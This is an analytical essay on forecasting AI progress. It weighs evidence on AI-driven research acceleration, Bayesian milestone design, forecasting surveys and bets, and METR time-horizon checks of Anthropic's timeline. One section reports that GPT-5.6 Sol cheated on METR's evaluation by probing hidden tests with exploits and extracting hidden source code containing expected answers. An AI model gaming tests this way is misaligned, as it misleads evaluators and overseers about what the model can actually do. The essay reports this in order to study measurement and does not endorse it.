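Wiblin points out that Anthropic's next model, released about two months later, returned to the old rate of progress even though staff had been using Mythos in their research. He thinks the jump probably came from size. Anthropic seems to have trained a much larger model than before, perhaps five times as large, and earlier than the past trend would suggest. If so, there should be another jump whenever a company trains a new largest model, followed by a return to the trend. He acknowledges that two models released so close together aren't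 enough evidence to settle this.

The technology writer Ramez Naam also doubted that Mythos showed an acceleration. Zvi reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that Naam converted Mythos's score to Epoch's scale and found a break only in Anthropic's trend. Anthropic had gone from well behind OpenAI to slightly ahead, which didn't change the industry's overall trend. Greenblatt questioned whether the comparison was meaningful. Naam repeated his doubts in September in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, where he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

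The lack of a visible acceleration doesn't rule out a modest one. At Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55x for all staff, his formula makes AI progress about 18% faster. The Epoch index would then rise by nearly 18 points a year instead of 15, a difference of less than 1.5 points after six months. A single large model could easily hide that difference or produce a similar one. A doubling of the pace would add an extra 7.5 points in six months, which would be hard to miss. Anthropic uses a doubling as its threshold for dramatic acceleration and has found no sustained acceleration of that size.

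Even large productivity gains might never appear as faster progress. A researcher told Wiblin that some work that took a year of a machine-learning PhD a decade ago now takes an afternoon, largely because of shared code. That is loosely a 365-fold gain, but progress stayed roughly constant over the decade because the remaining problems had become harder. AI companies' research teams have also grown from tens of people to thousands without a comparable increase in speed.

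### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues show that an "intelligence explosion" might not follow even if AI did all the research. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that one certainly would follow from a machine more intelligent than any person, because it could design even better machines. But if each improvement makes the next one harder to find, progress can slow down despite better researchers. Cunningham and colleagues therefore look for *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human staff, computation or other outside inputs.

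In their model this happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computation to reach the same capability. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, which makes the return 1, so 1% more effort eventually gives 1% more efficiency. Epoch's data suggest that each 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch index, so a gain of about 15% adds one point.

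The loop sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%, because that is enough to produce the next point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual increase at about 9%, based on the uplift engineers have reported since coding agents appeared. Each point would then lead to only about 0.6 of another, which would lead to about 0.35 more, and so on, for a total approaching 2.4 points including the first. A loop this strong would considerably amplify progress from other sources, but it would fade without them.

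The 9% figure depends on the accuracy of the reports behind it. If uplift rose from 1x to 4x over 15 points of the index, it grew about 9% per point. If it rose only to Greenblatt's figure of 1.55x, it grew 3% per point. Even accurate figures for staff would overstate the effect on research as a whole, because research also needs computation for experiments.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%. A 9% effect would then already be enough. But tenfold growth is hard to reconcile with their other numbers. Combined with a fourfold annual increase in training computation, it should add about 24 points a year to the index, but Epoch observes about 15. If efficiency tripled each year instead, the index would rise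 by about 16. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster and efficiency growth hasn't risen to match, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of AI capability on research has been increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, but it might be brief. AI will probably speed up some parts of model training, especially those where it can check its own work, much more than others. If software already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. Progress would then jump, and slow down again when the remaining parts became the bottleneck.

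The acceleration might also be confined to narrow abilities. An AI could get rapidly better at improving training algorithms while making much slower progress in law, management or laboratory science, where good data are scarce. Such narrow progress might be enough to produce an Automated Coder but not powerful AI. A forecast that goes straight from automated AI research to powerful AI needs evidence that the gains extend to other fields.

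Economic growth can also strengthen the loop. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data that help produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly happening already within AI companies. It is too slow to make an otherwise unlikely forecast for early 2027 plausible, but it matters for forecasts of 2029 or 2030.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". His claim and the conclusion of Cunningham and colleagues could both be right, because people use the term for anything from AI helping with its own development to AI doing all of it. AI is certainly helping, but the calibration suggests that the help wasn't yet enough to sustain an acceleration.

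A paper published the same month by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others reports that, according to some tentative extrapolations, AI will automate research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. That is close to OpenAI's target, but the agreement is less informative because Pachocki contributed to both. Mid-2028 is also more than a year after the date by which AI would have to automate nearly all AI research for Anthropic's forecast to hold.

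AI companies could narrow the range of estimates by publishing what they spend on researchers, experiments and AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues would ideally have companies randomly vary how much staff and computation each team gets, but that would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computation, or both. To test Greenblatt's formula, the question should be about staff who work twice as fast, since extra people are less useful than faster ones. An answer of 46% more algorithmic progress would match his exponent of 0.55, while 19% would match the 0.25 that Anthropic's estimate seems to imply.

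## Choosing milestones that tell rival forecasts apart

A forecaster who expects powerful AI in 2028 and another who expects it in 2045 will agree about much of what happens next year. To learn which of them is right before 2028, we need milestones to which they give different probabilities. Bayes' rule shows how much a milestone's arrival should change our minds:

odds after = odds before × P(milestone | first view) / P(milestone | second view)

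The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose we find the two views equally credible, so the odds are 1 to 1. If the first view gives a milestone an 80% chance of arriving by a certain date and the second gives it 20%, its arrival moves the odds to 4 to 1, or 80% for the first view. If the views instead give it 62% and 58%, the odds move only to 1.07 to 1, or 52%. A milestone that both sides expect, even an impressive one, is therefore a poor test.

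If the date passes without the milestone, the same rule applies to the chances of it not happening. In the first case those are 20% and 80%, so the odds fall to 1 to 4. Often one outcome is much more informative than the other. Suppose a milestone has a 95% chance under the early view and a 60% chance under the late view. Its arrival moves the odds to only 1.6 to 1, but its absence moves them to 1 to 8. Milestones that a forecast requires tend to be like this, because they are very likely if the forecast is right and many other people expect them too. If the chances are instead 15% and 1%, arrival would move the odds to 15 to 1, but the milestone probably won't arrive under either view.

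Weak tests can add up. If one forecast gives each of ten independent milestones a 62% chance and its rival gives each 58%, the arrival of all ten would move even odds to nearly 2 to 1 in favor of the first. But AI benchmarks are far from independent, since a better model usually improves on most of them at once.

For a test score, the likelihood ratio compares the probability of the actual score under each forecast. Suppose one forecast is a bell curve centred on 45% and the other is centred on 35%, both with a standard deviation of 15 points. A score of 41% moves even odds to 1.05 to 1 in favour of the higher forecast. Even a score of 60%, far above both forecasts, moves them only to 2.4 to 1.

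### The 2025 forecasting survey

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI published the results in an analysis it wrote with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The first five rows of the table are benchmarks related to AI research. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, a score of 0 matches the code the AI starts with and a score of 1 matches human experts. The risk levels come from OpenAI's safety framework.

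| Question | When people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity risk rises to medium | low | 60% chance | yes |
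| OpenAI's chemical, biological and nuclear risk rises to high | medium | 30% chance | yes |
| OpenAI's persuasion risk rises to high | medium | 40% chance | OpenAI dropped the category |
| OpenAI's model autonomy risk rises to medium | low | 65% chance | yes |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

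The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified. It was 13 points too low on OSWorld and 20 points too low on Cybench, where some people had expected companies to avoid publishing alarming scores. The accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. During the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median of those made afterward was about 10% too high.

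Forecasters did much worse on revenue, which was almost twice what they expected. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure. Many expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling from the true starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew 4.8-fold. Some forecasters also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 58% of the revenue ranges contained it, compared with 70% to 87% for each benchmark.

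Half of the forecasters expected HLMI by 2030, and Epoch compared their scores for predicting the five benchmarks with everyone else's. They averaged −0.014 and the rest averaged 0.059, on a scale where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. A difference at least that large would arise by chance 39% of the time. A year of unusually fast benchmark progress therefore gave almost no reason to trust one group's dates over the other's.

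People who expected HLMI early tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But someone can expect both high scores and a late date if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of how close HLMI is. Epoch names this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who doubts that benchmark results soon lead to automated jobs. If both expect a model to score 80% and it does, we can't tell from that result which of them is right.

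The survey also had few forecasters with very long timelines. Nine in ten expected HLMI by 2040, so about four fifths of the later group expected it in the 2030s. The two groups' views about 2025 may have been too similar for any question to separate them.

Lifland and Erdil could better test their disagreement by forecasting what follows from a score they both expect. For example, they could predict what share of a profession's tasks employers will hand over to AI in the two years after graders start to prefer its work to a professional's 95% of the time. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch quotes, said that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The revenue result counts against the second half of that remark. But Epoch's comparison of the two groups covers only the benchmarks,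 so it doesn't show which group came closer on revenue.

### Value of information

Forecasters usually choose questions by intuition or popularity. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a more systematic way to find informative ones. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and its risks and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, the "ultimate question". They then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would change that probability a lot, usually one for each of three dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. Their answers form a *conditional tree*, which branches on whether each event happens and gives a revised probability at the end of each branch.

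The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, estimating how likely the event was and, if it happened, how likely extinction would be. The researchers kept a small set of the questions, and the same eight people spent about 20 minutes on each.

The *value of information* of a question combines the two estimates. If c is the milestone and U is the ultimate question, it is

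P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a new probability q is from an old one p:

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The answer to the ultimate question would give a forecaster the most information possible, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). McCaslin and colleagues divide the information expected from a milestone by this maximum to get the percentage of a forecaster's uncertainty that the forecaster expects the milestone to remove.

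Suppose a forecaster gives powerful AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030. They give a certain milestone an even chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and would raise their forecast to 50% if it did and lower it to 10% if it didn't. The two divergences are 0.087 and 0.116, so the value of information is their average, 0.102. The maximum for a 30% forecast is 0.611, so the milestone would remove about 17% of the uncertainty. The table compares it with two others.

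| Milestone | Chance it happens | Powerful AI by 2030 if it does | Powerful AI by 2030 if it doesn't | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In real doubt | 50% | 50% | 10% | 17% |
| Dramatic but unlikely | 2% | 95% | 29% | 3% |
| Almost certain anyway | 90% | 31% | 21% | 0.4% |

The dramatic milestone would change the forecaster's mind most if it happened, but it probably won't happen, and its absence teaches them almost nothing.

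McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten popular ones from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 scored higher than every popular question. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). One of the best asks whether revenue from deep learning will double every two years until 2030. Its answer would remove, on average, 1.7% of a superforecaster's uncertainty. Learning whether a computer will pass a demanding Turing test by 2029, the subject of a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor, would remove 0.3%.

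The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method, because most of its 13 questions had already done well in the first round of ratings, whereas the popular questions were chosen only for their popularity. The sample was also tiny, and the differences between individual questions weren't statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The top near-term question, on whether AI systems would by 2030 be keeping large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money, averaged 3.6% of the maximum score. Nearly all of that came from one superforecaster, who scored 25%, while the other seven averaged about half a percent. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened.

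The ultimate question was about extinction, so the rankings don't carry over to forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. One of the popular questions was whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040, which is almost an arrival forecast. Knowing the answer would remove only 0.14% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction. Someone who wants milestones for powerful AI by 2030 would have to repeat the interviews with its arrival by that date as the ultimate question.

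To narrow down the 75 questions, McCaslin et al. asked colleagues who knew the worried experts well to guess which ones those experts would find informative. The guesses were poor. A question about AI buying goods on its own, picked at random from the bottom half of the colleagues' ratings, came second among the near-term questions in the experts' own ratings. Only four to six experts rated each question, so this could be chance, but it is a reason to ask opponents what would change their minds rather than guess.

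Small changes in a question can also matter. The experts in this study thought extinction would be more likely after AI had taken away people's access to money or voting. But in another project, the worried participants, who were largely the same people, thought catastrophe would be less likely after AI incidents that killed many people or did great damage. In an online discussion of the study, a Forecasting Research Institute researcher suggested that people might expect deaths to provoke a stronger response.

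### Disagreements that near-term questions leave open

That other project was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk, most of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts. They spent eight weeks looking for questions, mostly ones that would resolve by 2030, whose answers would change their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

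The sceptics and the worried group hardly converged. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's from 25% to 20%, and many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had moved them. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. Answering one of the best near-term questions they found should close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Another strong question was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Near-term economic effects and many measures of capability were weak tests.

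Simple arithmetic helps explain why such questions are hard to find. Suppose A gives powerful AI by 2032 a 60% chance, B gives it 10%, and both give some milestone a 50% chance. Suppose also that A would move to 80% if the milestone arrived and 40% if it didn't, while B would move to 15% or 5%. The gap between them would then be 65 points if it arrived and 35 if it didn't, which averages to the 50 points they started with. In general, two people who give a milestone the same probability can't expect it to bring them closer on average, even if both find it informative.

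Now suppose A gives the milestone an 80% chance and B gives it 20%. If it arrived, A would move from 60% to 70% and B from 10% to 30%. If it didn't, A would drop to 20% and B to 5%. These revisions are consistent with their starting probabilities. The gap between them would shrink from 50 points to either 40 or 15, so both outcomes bring them closer. This happens because they disagree about whether the milestone will arrive.

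The sceptics and the worried group disagreed mostly about the more distant future. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% and 88%. But when the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Events by 2030 probably won't settle which starting point is better.

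Disagreements about arrival dates should be easier to test when one of the dates is close, but forecasts of arrival in 2045 and in 2070 may hardly differ in what they predict for this decade.

### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

In late 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began the best-known attempt to find a near-term test of rival views of AI, in a series of written discussions. Christiano expected AI's economic effects to build up visibly, with world output doubling over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky thought AI might have modest effects until shortly before it became overwhelmingly powerful. They had trouble finding anything to bet on because the next few years could look much the same under both views.

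Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found that they disagreed about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for secondary-school students. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI could win a gold medal at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. If a reader started out thinking their views equally likely to be right, then by Bayes' rule a gold medal would move the odds to at least 2 to 1 in favor of Yudkowsky's view, while four years without one would move them to about 1.1 to 1 in favor of Christiano's.

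When Christiano recorded the bet in February 2022, he also wrote that if he lost, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. Each change roughly doubles the odds. Writing the numbers down in advance makes it harder to decide afterwards that the result didn't matter.

In July 2025, at the last contest the bet covered, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for gold. Yudkowsky's forecast was closer, but he too had thought gold was unlikely, or at least had not committed to a probability above 16%. The result therefore showed mainly that AI had improved at mathematics faster than either forecaster had been willing to predict.

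Sarma and colleagues describe forecasts that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected from 2021 onwards, in which both AI experts and superforecasters greatly underestimated progress on a benchmark of competition mathematics. By the second year the experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

The bet settled very little about whether AI progress would be sudden. Google DeepMind's systems had come within one point of gold a year earlier, although they took up to three days on some problems. That looks more like fast but gradual progress than a sudden jump. Christiano could lose the bet and still be right about the pattern of progress, because the bet was on the date of one achievement, while he and his opponent mainly disagreed about how suddenly progress would come. To test that, they would have needed to bet on the intermediate steps, such as the largest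 gain in one year.

### A checklist, applied to two proposed triggers

The table shows how well the two triggers that Sarma and colleagues propose for planners meet the criteria that the survey, the interviews and the bet suggest for a good milestone.

| Question | Software projects lasting several weeks | More than half of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Do the rival views give it clearly different probabilities? | Hardly, if the projects are easy to check | Yes, for a date in the next two or three years |
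| Does it concern the premise in dispute? | Only if the projects resemble ordinary work | Yes, if the dispute is about AI R&D feedback |
| Would it come early enough to be useful? | Yes | Perhaps only months before the endpoint, if feedback is strong |
| Does it have a deadline? | No | No |
| Could opponents agree that it had happened? | Only if they agree on the projects and a success rate | Not without a definition of "half" |
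| Could an irrelevant success satisfy it? | Yes, such as copying an existing program | Yes, if "half" means lines of code |
| Have the forecasters written down how far they would move? | No | No |

The first trigger is weak as it stands, because someone who expects powerful AI in 2045 can accept the trend leading to it as easily as someone who expects powerful AI in 2029. The best models had METR time horizons of at least 12 hours in July 2026. Two working weeks is 80 hours, or 2.7 more doublings. At four to seven months per doubling, AI would reach 80 hours between mid-2027 and early 2028. On easily checked projects, AI had arguably passed the trigger by the spring of 2026.

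The second trigger is closer to what forecasters disagree about, but it is hard to measure. Kwa's formula links a speed-up to the share of work that AI does. Under this formula, the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's research staff reported would mean a share of 75%, while Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55x would mean 35%. The trigger had therefore already been met at Anthropic if the staff's figure is right, but was still some way off if Greenblatt's is.

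Any milestone of the form "AI does this for the first time" risks being met by an irrelevant success. In 1984 a publisher released a book of prose and poems credited to a program called Racter, and people bought it because a computer had supposedly written it. Anyone using "AI publishes a book" as a milestone toward human-level writing would have had to count it.

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks designed to last for years, and no single one of these events led governments to change course. Sarma and colleagues prefer to match each indicator to a dispute. For example, the share of AI research that AI does bears on whether progress will accelerate, while productivity statistics bear on how quickly capability turns into economic change. Caution about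 trip wires makes sense for governments, which can't easily reverse a large programme. A forecaster can commit to more, because a probability is easy to revise in either direction.

A few additions would improve both triggers. For the first, a software company could set aside 20 projects that each took its engineers two to six weeks. The test would be whether, by the end of 2027, an AI can complete at least 16 of them within the company's own code, to the satisfaction of engineers who don't know who did the work. Someone who expects powerful AI in 2029 might give this an 80% chance, and someone who expects it in 2045 might give it 25%. Success would move even odds to 3.2 to 1 in favor of the earlier date, and failure would move them to 3.75 to 1 in favor of the later one. For the second, the rival forecasters could agree to use the share of researchers' working hours that AI has replaced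 on projects the company would have done anyway, and name someone outside the company to estimate it.

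## Deciding whether a milestone has been reached

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI declared that it had met the "research intern" goal, which covers some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the November edition, OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded on their own in October at 35% of tasks that take a person four to eight hours. Both statements can be true because the goal allowed human direction and required no particular success rate. But a forecaster who had predicted that AI would do half of all three-day tasks without help would almost certainly have to count that forecast as wrong.

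### What to decide, and when

Whether a milestone has been reached depends on which models count, which tasks they must do, how often they must succeed, what set-up they run in, who measures them and what counts as cheating. These questions are easiest to settle in that order, because the later choices depend on the earlier ones.

Forecasters have to say whether a model counts toward a milestone while only its developer can use it. They also need to allow for models that haven't been measured. METR posts its results on the page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warns readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable models. The page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. A model that METR hasn't measured might therefore have reached a milestone even if no model measured on the page has.

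The result can depend on the mix of tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. The same agents would have an overall success rate of 68% if there were four monitoring tasks for every coding task, but 36% if the proportions were reversed.

A success rate can also hide a lot of variation between tasks. GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An engineer who could tell these groups apart could rely on GPT-5 for some two-hour jobs.

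The set-up includes the tools around the model and the limits on its time and computation. METR chooses a set-up by trying the model on a small group of practice tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in the full test.

An outside evaluator is more credible than the developer but may not be free to publish everything. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had to approve the text, although METR says this did not change its conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

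Forecasters should specify the models, tasks, required success rate and treatment of cheating in advance, because changing any of these after seeing the results can make a missed milestone count as reached. They can't specify the set-up in as much detail, because better tools will appear, but they can agree on a rule, such as allowing any general-purpose tools. They should also name a second evaluator in case the first publishes nothing.

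### The March milestone

Greenblatt reconstructed a timeline from Anthropic's forecast. In Redwood Research's analysis, he proposed checking it by halving METR's 50% time horizon and comparing the result with the task lengths in the timeline.

The March 2026 milestone was a working day, or 8 hours. Because METR horizons are halved for this comparison, a model needed a horizon of 16 hours to reach it. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on METR's chart that month, had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR later put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". By these estimates, AI reached the milestone only if internal models count. They should, because the timeline describes work inside AI companies, and Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos in March. Even Opus 4.6 may have qualified, since Planned Obsolescence gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for its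 horizon.

In the timeline, AI also speeds up research engineers by 1.8x in March. Greenblatt later estimated 1.75x for Anthropic, and the company's research staff reported 4x, so this part was at least close.

By Greenblatt's rule, AI reached the March milestone. But the halving was a guess, and he wrote that the test would work only if halving remained a reasonable approximation. In spring 2026 he estimated that METR's tasks and ordinary work at AI companies differed by a factor of two or three. Dividing 16 hours by three gives 5.3 hours, rather than the 8 that halving gives.

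OpenAI's November figures allow a more direct check. In March, its agents succeeded at 23% of research tasks that take two to four hours and 13% of those that take four to eight, far short of completing most day-long tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that the time horizons implied by the Epoch index, measured at 80% success, are 33 times as long as those OpenAI's agents achieve in practice, even after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests.

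Some of that gap may arise because METR times people who are new to a task, and Greenblatt's milestone is defined the same way. If OpenAI's estimates are for someone who knows the code and works ten times faster than a newcomer, one of its four-hour tasks could be a week's work by Greenblatt's measure, and its agents would have come much closer to the milestone. Anthropic, which made the forecast, hasn't released comparable data. AI passed the agreed test in March, but without that data nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it could do most day-long engineering tasks there.

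### The June milestone and the limits of METR's tasks

By June, AI should have been completing most two-week tasks. Two weeks is 80 working hours, so the rule requires a METR horizon of 160 hours. That month, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

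| How METR treats cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Horizon halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | about 6 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | about 36 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given | over 135 hours |

Depending on how cheating is counted, Sol either falls far short of 80 hours or easily passes it. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a milestone about completed work, because a company that receives a faked result still has to do the job. But it can understate a model's ability, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that Sol comes out roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos when cheating counts as failure. Counting the attempts as successes assumes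 that Sol would have solved every one of those tasks honestly. Leaving them out gave METR no data for several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement, and adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

METR's tasks couldn't have confirmed the June milestone even with a perfectly honest model. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the milestone was ten times that long. The suite has few very long tasks, and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, notes that the human completion times for these tasks are more often guesses.

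Under METR's formula, with β at 0.83, the value that fits Redwood's projections, a model that succeeds at 70% of 16-hour tasks has a 50% time horizon of 44 hours, and one that succeeds at 80% has a horizon of 85 hours. With only ten tasks of that length, going from seven successes to eight would almost double the estimate.

METR's curve also assumes that making a task ten times longer always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. He found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. There is no data on the curve's shape beyond the longest tasks.

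The suite is best at comparing models on self-contained software, machine-learning and security tasks that take up to about two working days and that a computer can score. It can't show whether the June milestone has been reached. The estimate of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos can't show this either, because the true figure could be 20 hours or 160.

Other evidence suggests that the milestone was not reached. Based on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-run trend, METR believed that Sol wasn't significantly ahead of other leading models. Greenblatt's example for June was running a large model on an unfamiliar chip. This requires inference code, and in October OpenAI's agents were still failing three quarters of the tasks that involved writing inference and serving code.

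### September and December

AI missed the September milestone by so much that the choice of conversion hardly matters. In that milestone, AI completes most engineering tasks that take many months. If "many" means at least three, that is about 500 hours, and the rule requires a METR horizon of twice that, or 1,000 hours. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, who extrapolated from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index and put the best available models at 30 to 40 hours, about a thirtieth of the required horizon. In October, OpenAI's agents were completing about a third of its half-day tasks.

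In the timeline, AI also makes research engineers five times faster by September, which is harder to judge. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model in October said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier. Taken at face value, both figures pass the milestone, but METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Staff had answered informal polls with little effort, and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

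METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. That would mean AI alone was making progress about 1.8 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula for AI research, this requires all staff to work 4.2 times faster, and engineers probably gain more from AI than their colleagues do. However, METR thought the overall acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. With AI's share held at 80%, the formula gives a staff speed-up of 1.7x to 9x. The fivefold speed-up is therefore plausible, but nobody can confirm it from published evidence.

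The forecast milestone for December is that AI does virtually all research engineering. This can't be settled until the end of the month, but the evidence up to late November points to a clear miss. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly used AI as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions were not yet the main source of progress, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at just under half of two-to-four-hour tasks, and they would have to succeed at nearly all tasks within two months to meet the milestone. Claude had written a C compiler almost entirely on its own by March, but compilers are unusually easy to check.

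*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents METR's latest evaluations, which include longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This task depends more on research judgement than on engineering, so the result is mainly evidence about the next stage of the timeline, in which AI does all AI research by February 2027.

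### Ninety per cent of code

Amodei predicted in March 2025 that "in three to six months", or between June and September 2025, AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". He didn't specify whether he meant all the code in the world or only Anthropic's. He also didn't specify whether to count everything AI writes, including scripts that people use once and throw away, or only code that a company merges into its shared codebase.

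Greenblatt believed in late 2025 that the prediction hadn't come true, though he called the situation somewhat complicated. He thought AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's engineers committed and a larger share of one-off scripts. Anthropic later reported that Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code in May 2026 and more than 90% in November. Measured by Anthropic's merged code, the prediction came true between 8 and 14 months after September 2025. It was almost certainly wrong for the whole world's code too, since few organisations use AI as heavily as Anthropic. Nobody has published the figures needed to judge the prediction if one-off scripts count.

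Amodei also said that within twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all code. Because he said "may", no result could have proved him wrong.

Even if a prediction about AI's share of code comes true, we learn little about productivity from it. Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines a week by hand and AI adds 9,000. AI now writes 90% of the team's code, but people write as much as before, and the extra lines may not be worth much. Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. If AI wrote 80% of the code there when each engineer was merging eight times as much as in 2024, the 20% written by people would still be 1.6 times what each engineer merged in 2024.

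Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. If it takes up a fifth of the week and AI does 90% of it without using any of the engineer's time, the same work takes 82% of a week, an uplift of about 1.2x. This is at the low end of the 20 to 40% speed-up that Anthropic's employees reported in 2025.

### When the test causes the wrong verdict

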